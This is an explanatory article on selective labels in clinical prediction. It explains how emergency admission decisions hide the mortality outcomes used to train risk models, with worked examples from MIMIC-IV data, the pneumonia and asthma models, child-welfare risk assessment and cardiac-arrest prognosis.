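# Selective labels in clinical prediction: how admission decisions hide the outcomes used to train mortality models

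## Which deaths enter the training data

Selective labels are outcomes that a dataset records only for cases in which an earlier human decision went one way. Hospital models that predict death are a standard example. Developers train these models on past patients' records to predict a label, which is the outcome of interest. The label is usually in-hospital mortality, meaning death before discharge from a hospital stay. Patients whom the emergency department sends home have no hospital stay, so the model learns only from patients whom clinicians chose to admit. If a patient who was sent home dies there two days later, the hospital's data often won't include the death.

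Clinicians admit patients who seem likely to get worse, and they judge this partly from information that nobody enters in the record. Admitted patients can therefore differ in risk from patients sent home, even when their records are identical. Statisticians have known about related problems since 1946, but the name "selective labels" dates from 2017.

### From triage to the ward

MIMIC-IV is a database of de-identified records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, an academic hospital in Boston, and is available to credentialed researchers. *MIMIC-IV-ED* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the database's emergency department records, which cover 2011 to 2019, in enough detail to follow a patient through the department.

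Every arriving patient goes through triage, a quick assessment of how urgent the case is, before anyone decides whether to admit them. Staff measure temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation and blood pressure. They ask why the patient came and how bad the pain is, and assign an acuity score from 1 (most severe) to 5.

During the stay that follows, staff chart further vital signs at irregular intervals and list the medicines the patient was already taking, and an automated cabinet logs the drugs it dispenses. The log omits the large volumes of fluid used in resuscitation because they do not come from the cabinet, and Johnson and colleagues warn that even the placement of a breathing tube is not clearly documented. Trained coders add diagnoses for billing after the patient has left the department, which is too late for a prediction at triage.

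The database records how each emergency visit ended. MIMIC's *The edstays table* lists 241,632 visits that ended with the patient going home and 158,010 that ended in admission. Another 7,025 ended in transfer to another facility, where the patient may have died without the death appearing in the Boston data. In 13,746 visits, the patient left without being seen, walked out, or left against medical advice, so a small part of the missing outcomes results from the patient's decision rather than the clinician's. The department also had 377 deaths. The database records these as a way the visit ended, but they don't count as in-hospital mortality as defined above because no hospital stay had begun.

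Admission creates the label. It opens a new record with its own identifier, and MIMIC attaches to each such record a flag that is 1 if the patient died during that hospitalization and 0 if the patient survived to discharge. The flag doesn't cover deaths after discharge, so a patient who is discharged alive on Tuesday and dies on Thursday counts as a survivor. Patients in intensive care have much more detailed records of fluids, procedures and bedside observations, but the same death flag.

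### Counting the missing outcomes

Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring*, prepared these records for a statistical model that treats admission to the ward and to intensive care as successive decisions. They started from 425,087 emergency visits. Clinicians admitted the patient to an ordinary ward in 182,803 of them and directly to intensive care in 20,213. A further 8,368 went to intensive care later, from the ward, so the first figure already includes them. The number of visits without any in-hospital outcome is then

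425,087 − 182,803 − 20,213 = 222,071,

which is 52% of the total.

| Path | Visits | Share | In-hospital outcome in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department only | 222,071 | 52.2% | No |
| Ward only | 174,435 | 41.0% | Yes |
| Ward, then intensive care | 8,368 | 2.0% | Yes |
| Directly to intensive care | 20,213 | 4.8% | Yes |

The exact share depends on what counts as an admission. MIMIC's own tally of 158,010 admissions is about 45,000 lower than the total that Sadhuka and colleagues reached, and would leave some 63% of visits without an outcome. Observation stays probably account for much of the difference, since the hospital opens an admission record for several kinds of them. Either way, more than half of the visits drop out. The gap does not close if one counts people instead of visits and waits for them to come back: in the wider database, which runs to 2022, Johnson, Bulgarelli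 and colleagues (2024), in *MIMIC-IV*, count 141,175 patients out of 364,627 who were only ever seen in the emergency department. (Linked state death records fill part of the gap, but a model of in-hospital mortality does not use them.)

The number of deaths that might be missing is harder to estimate than the number of visits. Sadhuka and colleagues report that about 13% of the women and 12% of the men who reached intensive care died there, compared with 0.5% and 0.6% on the wards. Because the death rate falls so steeply from intensive care to the wards, deaths soon after being sent home are presumably rarer still. But about 222,000 visits ended with the patient being sent home. If one in a thousand of those visits were followed by an early death at home, 222 deaths would have no label, compared with roughly a thousand recorded on the wards.

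Some notation makes the problem easier to state. Let X stand for the recorded data about a patient at the moment of prediction, D for the decision (admission or discharge), and Y for death, with Y = 1 if the patient died and Y = 0 otherwise. Every visit has an X and a D. Researchers see Y only if D is admission. A triage model ought to estimate

P(Y = 1 | X),

the probability of death given the recorded data, for anybody who comes in. The data directly support an estimate of something else:

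P(Y = 1 | X, D = admission),

the probability of death among patients with those data whom clinicians admitted. The two are equal if, among patients with the same X, those with and without a recorded outcome have the same risk. Statisticians call this assumption missing at random.

### Why the model is wanted at triage anyway

Such a model has the right training data only for admitted patients, but its use at triage can't be limited to them because no one has been admitted yet. Johnson and colleagues describe human attention as the scarce resource that staff have to ration in the waiting room. In *LLM-Assisted Emergency Triage Benchmark*, Sebastian, Tobden and Solaiman (2025) built a test set for triage models from the same Boston records. They want to predict deterioration so that staff can direct their attention to the patients most in need while there is still time to intervene.

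Developers cannot restrict the model to patients who will be admitted later, because nobody knows yet who they are. The restriction would also remove much of the model's benefit, since staff hardly need a model to recognize that a patient in shock might die. A warning is most useful for a patient they would otherwise have sent home, and the training data contain no outcomes for that kind of patient.

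### What the clinician saw and the data do not hold

Clinicians base their decisions on X and on what they learn by talking to the patient, which makes it harder to assume that outcomes are missing at random given X. Sadhuka and colleagues give the example of slurred speech, which would alarm a doctor and bears on the risk of death but has no field in the data. Visible discomfort is another example. Such facts, which influence both the decision and the outcome but are absent from the dataset, are called unobservables.

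Whether a fact is unobservable depends partly on the dataset. According to MIMIC's *The triage table*, staff originally typed vital signs and pain as free text, and the curators removed entries that they could not easily convert into numbers. Researchers therefore cannot see what a nurse wrote there in words, although the doctor could. Modellers then discard more information. Sadhuka and colleagues reduced the free-text reason for the visit to ten categories, and they let their model use age only from admission onwards because, they say, the hospital collects it then. Triage staff can see roughly how old a patient is, so age is another unobservable for a model that lacks it. Researchers could easily add an approximate age by linking the emergency records to the rest of MIMIC-IV, but this would not recover signs such as slurred speech.

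### The name, and its older relatives

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, credits Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, with coining the term "selective labels". In their main example, a judge decides whether to release a defendant on bail before trial, and people can observe whether the defendant fails to return to court only if the judge releases them. The 2017 paper also proposes contraction, a method that uses differences between human decision-makers to compare them with models.

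D'Amour met the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that a human loan officer had approved, it was easy to check the model against the repayment data, but when the model would have approved a loan that the officer had refused, there was no repayment data to check. Emergency departments have the same asymmetry. Researchers can look up what happened to an admitted patient whom a model rates as safe, but if the model rates a patient who went home as high-risk, they cannot tell from the hospital's data whether the rating was right.

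Medical statisticians had already found much the same problem in two other ways. The earlier work goes back to Berkson (1946), *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. Berkson showed that when one disease is tabulated against another among hospital patients, the two can appear related even if they are unrelated outside the hospital.

Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 100 have kidney stones and 100 have pneumonia, independently, so that 10 have both and 810 have neither. The hospital admits everyone with either condition, and also one in ten of the others for unrelated reasons, which adds 81 people. Among the 100 hospital patients with kidney stones, 10 (10%) have pneumonia, the same rate as in the town. Among the 171 without kidney stones, 90 (53%) have pneumonia. A researcher with access only to hospital records might wrongly conclude that kidney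 stones protect against pneumonia. The difference arises because patients without stones had to be admitted for some other reason, which was often pneumonia.

Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023), in *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, work through a similar invented case with gout and rheumatoid arthritis. Across all 10,000 patients the risk ratio is 1.0, meaning that arthritis is equally common with and without gout. Among the 1,427 who attend the rheumatology clinic it falls to 0.11. ("Collider" is the technical word for a variable, such as attending a clinic, that two others both influence.)

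For mortality models, the worrying version of Berkson's paradox replaces one of the two diseases with a recorded sign and the other with an unobserved factor. A clinician who admits a patient with reassuring blood pressure and a normal pulse usually has some other reason, and may never have written it down. Among admitted patients, good recorded values therefore tend to occur with bad signs that are not in X, even if the two are unrelated among all patients who arrive.

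Diagnostic testing has a related problem, called verification bias. Researchers want to know how accurate a cheap test is, but doctors perform the definitive test mostly on people whose cheap test came back positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men above some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so there is little information on how many men below it have cancer.

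Suppose, in another invented example, that 100 of 1,000 men have cancer. The blood test is positive for 60 of them and for 90 of the 900 healthy men. Its sensitivity, the share of sick people who test positive, is 60%, and its specificity, the share of healthy people who test negative, is 90%. Doctors biopsy all 150 men with a positive test but only one in ten of the 850 with a negative one, and find 4 cancers among those 85. Among the biopsied men, 60 of the 64 with cancer had tested positive, an apparent sensitivity of 94%, and 81 of the 171 without cancer had tested negative, an apparent specificity of 47%. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes errors in the same directions when only people with positive results get the definitive test.

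Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that it uses the proportion of verified patients who have the disease to estimate how many unverified patients with the same test result have it. In the example, 4 cancers in 85 biopsies implies 40 among all 850 men with a negative test. This is exactly right because the doctors chose a representative group for biopsy. If they had chosen men who complained of symptoms, the same calculation would have given too many cancers. The correction therefore relies on the missing-at-random assumption again, with biopsy in place of hospital admission.

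### Ranking and calibration

Researchers usually grade a mortality model on two properties, and a model can have one without the other. The first is how well it ranks patients, for which the standard measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on how the model orders patients, so doubling every predicted risk would not change it.

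Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual outcomes. If a well-calibrated model predicts a 5% risk of death for each of 1,000 patients, there should be about 50 deaths. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), researchers group patients by predicted risk, find the gap between the average prediction and the observed share of deaths in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A department needs calibration if it sets a fixed cut-off, such as extra monitoring above 2%, but ranking is enough if it only wants to decide whom to see first.

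Both measures require Y, so on ordinary hospital data they describe only the admitted patients. A model that scores well on those patients may do worse on others, as Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) found for a related problem in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from emergency patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries, to predict which patients would then need a stent or bypass surgery. Among catheterized patients, the AUROC was between 0.740 and 0.770. Among patients whom doctors had not sent for testing, the researchers compared the same models' scores with major cardiac events over the next 30 days, and the AUROC was between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing. The comparison is imperfect because the outcome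 changed along with the patients, and a cardiac event within 30 days is only a proxy for a missed diagnosis. However, noise in the proxy alone would tend to move the AUROC towards 0.5, and these values were below 0.5, which means that untested patients who went on to have an event tended to have received lower scores than those who did not.

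## Unrecorded deaths and outcomes that never happened

When an emergency department sends a patient home, a "missing outcome" can be one that happened but wasn't recorded or one that never happened. If a woman dies at home soon afterwards, someone with the right permissions could find her death certificate, even if the hospital has no record of her death. But nobody can look up whether she would have survived if she had been admitted, because she never was.

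Statisticians handle this with potential outcomes. A potential outcome is what would happen to a patient under a given decision, whether or not anyone made that decision. Y(admit) = 1 if the patient would die after being admitted, and Y(discharge) = 1 if she would die after being sent home. Every patient has both potential outcomes, but only one occurs. To make the two comparable, Y has to be an outcome that can happen after either decision, such as death within 30 days, rather than in-hospital mortality.

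### Three risks of death

With two potential outcomes, "this patient's risk of death" is ambiguous. A model could estimate any of these:

- **Risk under usual care**, P(Y = 1 | X): the share of patients with recorded data X who die when clinicians go on deciding as they do now.
- **Risk if admitted**, P(Y(admit) = 1 | X): the share who would die if clinicians admitted all of them.
- **Risk if sent home**, P(Y(discharge) = 1 | X): the share who would die if clinicians sent all of them home.

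Take 1,000 invented patients with identical records. Clinicians admit the 400 who look worse and send the other 600 home.

| | Deaths if admitted | Deaths if sent home |
|---|---|---|
| 400 whom clinicians admitted | 16 (in the hospital's data) | 60 (never happened) |
| 600 whom clinicians sent home | 3 (never happened) | 6 (happened, often unrecorded) |
| All 1,000 | 19 | 66 |

Usual care leads to 16 + 6 = 22 deaths, a risk of 2.2%. The risk if admitted is 1.9% and the risk if sent home is 6.6%. The hospital's own data show 16 deaths in 400 admissions, or 4.0%, which is none of the three. Researchers who trace the six deaths at home will get the 2.2% exactly right, but they still won't have the 6.6%, because 60 of the 66 deaths behind it are hypothetical. (The example supposes that admission saves lives. How often it does is an empirical question.)

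Risk under usual care is the right quantity for forecasting how many of today's arrivals will die, for example. A tool that advises on admission needs each patient's risk of death if sent home. Ideally, it would also have the risk if admitted, since some patients are likely to die either way and admission would help them little.

van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, make the general case for treatments that begin after the moment of prediction. One of their examples is QRISK3, which estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. Its developers ignored whether people started taking statins during those years. Some did, which lowered their risk, so the estimates are lower than they would be for people who never take the drug. A doctor who reads the number as the risk without statins will prescribe too few of them. Sperrin,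 Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, point out that doctors implicitly read it that way whenever they use a model to decide whom to treat.

van Geloven and colleagues also consider two other targets. One counts the treatment itself as a bad outcome, as a triage model would if it predicted "death or transfer to intensive care". The other counts only events that happen before treatment starts, such as deaths on a transplant waiting list. They conclude that only the risk without treatment can inform the decision to treat. The other estimates all depend on how doctors used to decide, and they stop being accurate once doctors change their decisions in response to them.

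Inpatient data are enough to estimate a patient's risk of death if admitted, provided outcomes are missing at random. Estimating the risk if the patient is sent home requires a further assumption, and a well-known set of pneumonia models shows how that assumption can fail.

### The pneumonia models

In the 1990s, a Pittsburgh group wanted to identify as many pneumonia patients as possible who could safely be treated at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997), in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, trained eight models on 9,847 patients and tested them on another 4,352. The models ranged from logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted risk factors, to a neural network. All 14,199 were inpatients, from 78 hospitals in 23 US states.

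The database had 46 findings per patient, such as age, breathing rate and blood chemistry. Abstracters had recorded the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, so some values may postdate the decision the models were meant to support. Patients counted as dead if they died in hospital within 60 days, and as alive if they were discharged or transferred, even if they died later.

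About 11% of the test patients died. Cooper and colleagues used each model to select the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, then counted how many of those patients had died. When a model was used to select about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died. The eight models' error rates were all within one percentage point of each other.

These error rates apply to patients treated in hospital. To draw conclusions about home treatment, Cooper and colleagues assume that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. In the notation above, a very low P(Y(admit) = 1 | X) implies a very low P(Y(discharge) = 1 | X). They call the assumption pragmatic, since their database had no outpatients. An ideal database would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital, but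 they considered such a trial unethical because it would send some severely ill patients home. They suggested randomizing clinicians to work with or without the decision aid instead, and they planned further models using outpatient data.

Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, had already stated much the same assumption in a study of the same patients. Their program produced if-then rules for choosing between admission and outpatient treatment. They called its two outputs "high risk" and "low risk" because they reasoned that a model trained on inpatients had really learned to predict inpatient mortality. The clinicians wanted no more than about 1% of the "low risk" group to have died. One set of rules achieved this by labelling 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients low risk, of whom 15 had died. All 1,521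 had been treated in hospital, so the study could not measure what their death rate would have been at home.

The assumption seems reasonable for a healthy 25-year-old with mild symptoms, but it fails for patients whose risk is low because of the care they receive in hospital.

### Asthma

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes such patients in the Pittsburgh project. On one of the project's pneumonia datasets, the rule-learning program produced the rule that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule reflected a real pattern in the data. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. An admission tool that followed the rule would have sent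 asthmatic patients home.

The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But the team decided not to use them on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, such as by removing that variable, but nobody could see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, for example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk too. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could find its weight on asthma and change it.

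Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a more accurate kind of model that people can still read. It adds up a separate curve for each variable, plus a few terms for pairs of variables:

score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A standard formula then turns the score into a probability. Doctors can look at a graph of each f, which makes odd patterns easy to spot. The model's AUROC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that the latter two effects had the same cause as the asthma effect.

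The proposed repair is for an expert to edit the model, either by deleting the asthma term so that it adds nothing to the score or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) demonstrates the first edit, which gives asthmatic patients an average risk, and calls it conservative because their risk should arguably be above average.

The data can't show how far above average the expert should set the risk for asthma, because they contain no asthmatic patients whom doctors treated at home. Any value the expert chooses comes from medical knowledge or guesswork. Editing also depends on someone noticing that a graph looks wrong. Asthma stood out because the model showed it lowering the risk of death, when doctors expected it to raise the risk. If intensive care had only reduced a tripled risk to a doubled one, the graph would have shown asthma raising the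 risk and probably nobody would have changed it, although the model would still have understated the danger of sending those patients home.

Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, object to the repair for a more basic reason. The 1997 models estimated a patient's chance of surviving with usual inpatient care, but the users wanted to know the chance of surviving at home without it. Lasko and colleagues credit the 2015 paper with showing why readable models are valuable, but think it should have pointed out the violated assumption instead of patching the weights that looked counterintuitive. They seem right about what went wrong, but a hospital that has only inpatient data and intends to use a model anyway is better off with the edit than without it.

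### Why recording every death would not remove the pattern

Suppose researchers could trace every pneumonia patient, including those sent home. Another invented example has 1,000 patients with asthma and 1,000 without.

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 980, of whom 49 die (5%) | 600, of whom 66 die (11%) |
| Sent home | 20, of whom 3 die (15%) | 400, of whom 4 die (1%) |
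| All | 1,000, of whom 52 die (5.2%) | 1,000, of whom 70 die (7.0%) |

Inpatient data give a death rate of 5% with asthma and 11% without. Complete data give 5.2% and 7.0%, so the gap narrows, but asthma still looks protective. Asthmatic patients do die less often under usual care, but this is because doctors admit nearly all of them. If the 20 who went home are typical, sending all 1,000 home would lead to about 150 deaths.

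Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, uses the asthma case to make this point in general terms. There is no reason to think anyone miscounted the deaths in the pneumonia data. The labels recorded actual mortality, but physicians wanted to know about mortality with other things equal, particularly care, and more accurate labels cannot close that gap. *Reliable Decision Support using Counterfactual Models* (2017) warns that asthmatic patients might have received less care if hospitals had used the model to assess risk.

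In the example, the gap narrowed because part of it came from selective labels. Doctors had sent home the healthier patients without asthma, so those who remained in the inpatient data were sicker. Something similar may have happened in the real data if doctors admitted asthmatic patients with mild pneumonia but sent home equally mild cases without asthma. Tal reports that the intensive-care explanation came from conversations with physicians and calls it the likely cause. That explanation is plausible, but selection may also have contributed. Tracing deaths after discharge would remove the part of the pattern due to selection and leave the part due to treatment.

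"Admission" also covers more than one treatment. If hospitals send asthmatic patients to intensive care and other patients to an ordinary ward, the asthmatic patients' low risk if admitted depends on that practice continuing. If a hospital started sending them to an ordinary ward because their predicted risk was low, the prediction would be wrong.

The same thing can happen along a scale of measurement, with predicted risk falling as the patient's condition gets worse. This is sometimes called paradoxical risk. Imagine a blood test for which doctors start an effective treatment whenever the result is above 5. Patients at 4.9 go untreated and 6% of them die. Patients at 5.1 are slightly sicker, but they get the treatment and only 4% die. A model trained on these patients will rate 5.1 as safer than 4.9. That prediction is accurate as long as the treatment rule stays in place, but it would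 be dangerous to drop the rule because of it. *Interpretability, Then What?* describes odd steps in the age curve of a pneumonia model, with risk rising suddenly at about 86 and falling for the oldest patients. A change in treatment could explain steps like these, but so could small numbers of very old patients.

### Estimating risk under one chosen decision

If users want to know a patient's risk if sent home, a model can target that risk explicitly. Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, take this approach for child-welfare hotlines, where staff decide whether to investigate a family after a call. An investigation can reduce the risk to the child, so a model trained on what happened after past calls will underestimate the danger in families whom the agency investigated and helped. Coston and colleagues instead estimate the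 risk under a baseline decision, in this case not investigating.

The equivalent baseline for an emergency department is discharge. Put in those terms, their method relies on three assumptions.

1. **Consistency.** A patient's observed outcome is the potential outcome for the decision that the clinician took, and one patient's decision does not affect another patient's outcome. This is doubtful when a hospital is full and each admission leaves one bed fewer for everybody else.
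2. **Exchangeability.** Among patients with the same X, the decision is unrelated to Y(discharge). It fails if clinicians act on unobservables such as slurred speech. Coston and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.
3. **Weak positivity.** Every kind of patient has some chance of the baseline decision. No clinician sends home a patient in shock, so researchers have to leave such patients out, which costs little.

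Given these assumptions,

P(Y(discharge) = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, D = discharge),

and the recipe is simple: train the model on the patients who went home. But those are exactly the patients whose deaths the hospital's data lack. Coston and colleagues observe an outcome for every case, and they contrast this with lending. An emergency department must first find the deaths at home and then defend exchangeability.

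Earlier work on child welfare had predicted whether the authorities would place a child outside the home. Placement can happen only after an investigation, so this outcome is available only for investigated cases, just as in-hospital mortality is available only for admitted patients. Coston and colleagues instead predicted whether anyone would call the hotline about the child again within six months, which can happen whether or not the case is investigated.

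A model of baseline risk also needs a suitable test. Comparing its predictions with what actually happened would penalize it for the cases in which an intervention worked. Coston and colleagues estimate baseline outcomes for everyone by averaging

s(X) + [(1 − T) / (1 − π(X))] × (Y − s(X)),

where s(X) is the estimated risk without an investigation, T is 1 if staff investigated and 0 otherwise, and π(X) is the estimated probability of an investigation. For investigated families the second term is zero, and only the estimate s(X) remains. For the others, it corrects the estimate by the actual error, and gives more weight to families of a kind that staff usually investigate. Statisticians call this method doubly robust because it gives the right average in large samples if either s or π is correct. It offers no protection if exchangeability fails.

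In a simulation where both potential outcomes were known, 40% of cases would have had bad outcomes without intervention, but only 17% had bad outcomes in the observed data. The usual evaluation ranked a model of observed outcomes above a model of baseline risk, while the doubly robust evaluation correctly ranked the baseline risk model higher. The two evaluations gave the same conflicting rankings on more than 30,000 real calls from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

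Nobody knows the true risk in real calls, so Coston and colleagues also checked the models against social workers' later decisions. If the county had used the models to select half of the calls for investigation, the model of observed outcomes would have missed nearly half of the children whom the authorities later placed outside the home. The baseline model would have missed 27%. This is decent evidence that the baseline model is better, provided that social workers can recognize risk.

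### When treatment decisions remove the outcome

Cardiac arrest shows the problem of outcomes that never happened separately from the problem of unrecorded deaths, because hospitals record nearly every relevant death. Many patients remain in a coma after their hearts are restarted. If doctors think that a patient will not wake up, the family usually agrees to withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The death is in the data, but nobody can know whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. A model that counts all such deaths as failures to recover will partly learn to predict when doctors withdraw life support. If doctors then rely on the model, its predictions can lead them to withdraw life support from similar patients, whose deaths will seem to confirm those predictions.

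In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) asked experts to estimate the chance that patients who had died would have woken up and left hospital alive had life support continued. The 1,431 patients, all from one US hospital, had died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another arrest. The study included the last two causes of death because doctors might have limited those patients' treatment in ways that the records do not show. Three or four experts reviewed each case, including the original brain scans, and independently chose one of seven categories, from "no chance" to "more likely than not".

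The typical estimate was below 1%, a threshold that Elmer and colleagues chose because clinicians and others had identified it as clinically relevant. All the experts put the chance below 1% for 518 patients (36%) and at 1% or more for 227 (16%). They disagreed about which side of 1% the remaining 686 patients (48%) were on.

How a developer handles patients with unknown outcomes can greatly affect a model's predictions, and the usual tests may not reveal this. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025), in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, compared ten ways of labelling these patients, some based on past decisions and others on experts' estimates. The resulting models performed similarly on patients with known outcomes. But for 19.6% of the test patients with unknown outcomes, at least one model predicted no chance of recovery while another predicted a chance above 10%.

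Shen, Huang and colleagues measured the trade-off directly in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (August 2026). Their 2,497 patients came from the same registry. The outcome was known for 1,068 patients, of whom 726 recovered. The other 1,429 had unknown outcomes, and each had three to five expert estimates. The researchers converted these estimates to probabilities and averaged them for each patient. They then trained neural networks to predict the known outcomes while staying close to the experts' averages for the other patients, and varied how much weight those averages received. In the models that used the experts' estimates, they also gave extra weight to patients known to have done badly.

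They tested every model on patients who were not in its training data. The Brier score in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better.

| Training | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts, unknown outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
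| Moderate weight on experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strong weight on experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three models have similar AUROCs. Yet for patients whose outcomes are unknown, the first model's predictions differ from the experts' by an average of 41 percentage points, and the third's by only 5. The third model's closer agreement with the experts comes with very poor probabilities for patients whose outcomes are known. Predicting a 50% chance of recovery for every patient in that group would give a Brier score of 0.25, and predicting the group's average of 68% would give about 0.22, so even the moderate model does slightly worse than a constant prediction. Shen and colleagues present the choice between such models as a trade-off that developers should make openly. On these numbers, neither of the expert-weighted models looks usable for the whole population.

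The first model is probably far too optimistic about the patients who died. Doctors had judged those patients hopeless, often on the basis of brain scans and recordings of electrical activity in the brain. The experts saw these too, but the model's inputs did not include them. This is the problem of unobservables again, except that the decision is to withdraw life support rather than to discharge the patient.

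But the size of the error is uncertain because, as Shen and colleagues stress, the experts' estimates are not observed outcomes. The experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic. Those who worked at the treating hospital gave lower estimates than those who worked elsewhere. Experts also learn which cases are hopeless partly from patients whose doctors withdrew life support, so they may share the bias the study was designed to avoid. All the patients came from one center. The main analysis converted most categories to probabilities using the top of each range, so "more than 0 and up to 1%" became 1%.

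Researchers could ask a panel about emergency patients in the same way, but the reviews would take a lot of time. Elmer and colleagues' experts spent 1,032 hours on their reviews, or about 43 minutes of expert time per patient. At that rate, reviewing the roughly 222,000 Boston emergency visits without an in-hospital outcome would take about 160,000 hours. A panel would also be the wrong way to find out whether those patients survived at home, because that outcome did occur and researchers can try to look it up.

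## Why a model trained on admitted patients misjudges the others

Until someone traces the deaths among patients sent home, developers can train their models only on admitted patients. To see how far this selection alone can distort the models, suppose that each patient has the same risk of death whether admitted or not. The clinician's decision then affects only whether the hospital records the outcome.

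### The missing-at-random condition

The admitted patients are enough to learn from if

P(Y = 1 | X, D = admission) = P(Y = 1 | X).

The missing-at-random assumption is that once you know a patient's record, X, learning that a clinician admitted the patient tells you nothing more about the risk. This can hold even if clinicians don't choose patients at random. For example, they could admit everyone with a heart rate above 120 and a random one in five of the rest, because heart rate is in X. The assumption fails if clinicians base their decisions on information that is related to the risk but is not in X.

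Researchers disagree about how often it is safe to assume that outcomes are missing at random, meaning that selection depends on the record alone. Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues (2024), in *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, describe four cases distinguished by the computer scientist Bianca Zadrozny. Selection can be unrelated to both record and outcome, depend on the record alone, depend on the outcome alone, or depend on the record, the outcome and other features. They work on the second case because they consider it the most important in practice. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, thinks the assumption is rarely credible for data that researchers collect by passive observation. He sees scientific consensus behind it only for an ideal randomized experiment.

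For emergency admissions Manski seems to be right, because you can learn a lot from a patient's appearance. *Comparison of systematic triage with clinical assessment in prediction of short-term mortality* describes a test at Hillerød University Hospital in Denmark. A trained nurse sorted patients into four urgency categories with the department's standard triage tool. A phlebotomist, whose job is drawing blood, sorted the same patients after a look at them and a word about their main complaint. Over 6,383 admissions, the AUROC for death within 30 days was 0.62 for the nurse's categories and 0.73 for the phlebotomist's. A model with the raw vital signs would probably do better than four coarse categories, so the comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of looking at the patient. But the two sets of categories agreed barely more often than they would by chance, which suggests that the phlebotomist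 noticed something the tool didn't capture.

### A thousand patients with the same record

Take 1,000 invented patients whose records are identical. To a clinician, 100 of them look ill, and 10% of those will die. The other 900 look well, and 0.5% of those will die. Clinicians admit 90 of the first group and 180 of the second. (The deaths in the table are expected numbers, hence the fractions.)

| | All | Admitted | Sent home |
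|---|---|---|---|
| Look ill | 100, of whom 10 die | 90, of whom 9 die | 10, of whom 1 dies |
| Look well | 900, of whom 4.5 die | 180, of whom 0.9 die | 720, of whom 3.6 die |
| Total | 1,000, of whom 14.5 die | 270, of whom 9.9 die | 730, of whom 4.6 die |
| Mortality | 1.45% | 3.7% | 0.63% |

All 1,000 patients have the same record, so a model must give them the same predicted risk of death. A model trained on the admitted patients predicts 3.7%, which is two and a half times the true average and almost six times the mortality of the patients who went home. A larger dataset would not help, since training on ten million patients admitted in the same way would also give 3.7%.

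The model's error grows as clinicians get better at identifying which patients look ill. If they had admitted 270 patients at random, the admitted patients would have shown the correct mortality rate of 1.45%. If they had admitted only the 100 ill-looking patients, the model would have learned a rate of 10%.

Some developers instead count every discharged patient as a survivor, which Sadhuka and colleagues describe as common in earlier work on selective labels. That gives 9.9 deaths in 1,000 patients, or 0.99%. This estimate has the smaller error of the two in this example, but it is still about a third too low because it misses the deaths that happened at home, which were about a third of the total.

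### What the data allow without assumptions

Suppose a researcher refuses to assume anything about the patients who went home. Overall mortality is a weighted average of mortality in the two groups:

P(Y = 1) = 3.67% × 0.27 + P(Y = 1 | D = discharge) × 0.73.

The hospital's data include every number here except the mortality of discharged patients, which could be anything from 0 to 100%. Overall mortality is therefore between 0.99%, if none of them died, and 0.99% + 73% = 74%, if all of them did. Manski gives the general formula for such worst-case bounds, first proposed in 1989. Their width equals the share of outcomes that are missing, which would be 52 percentage points for the Boston emergency visits.

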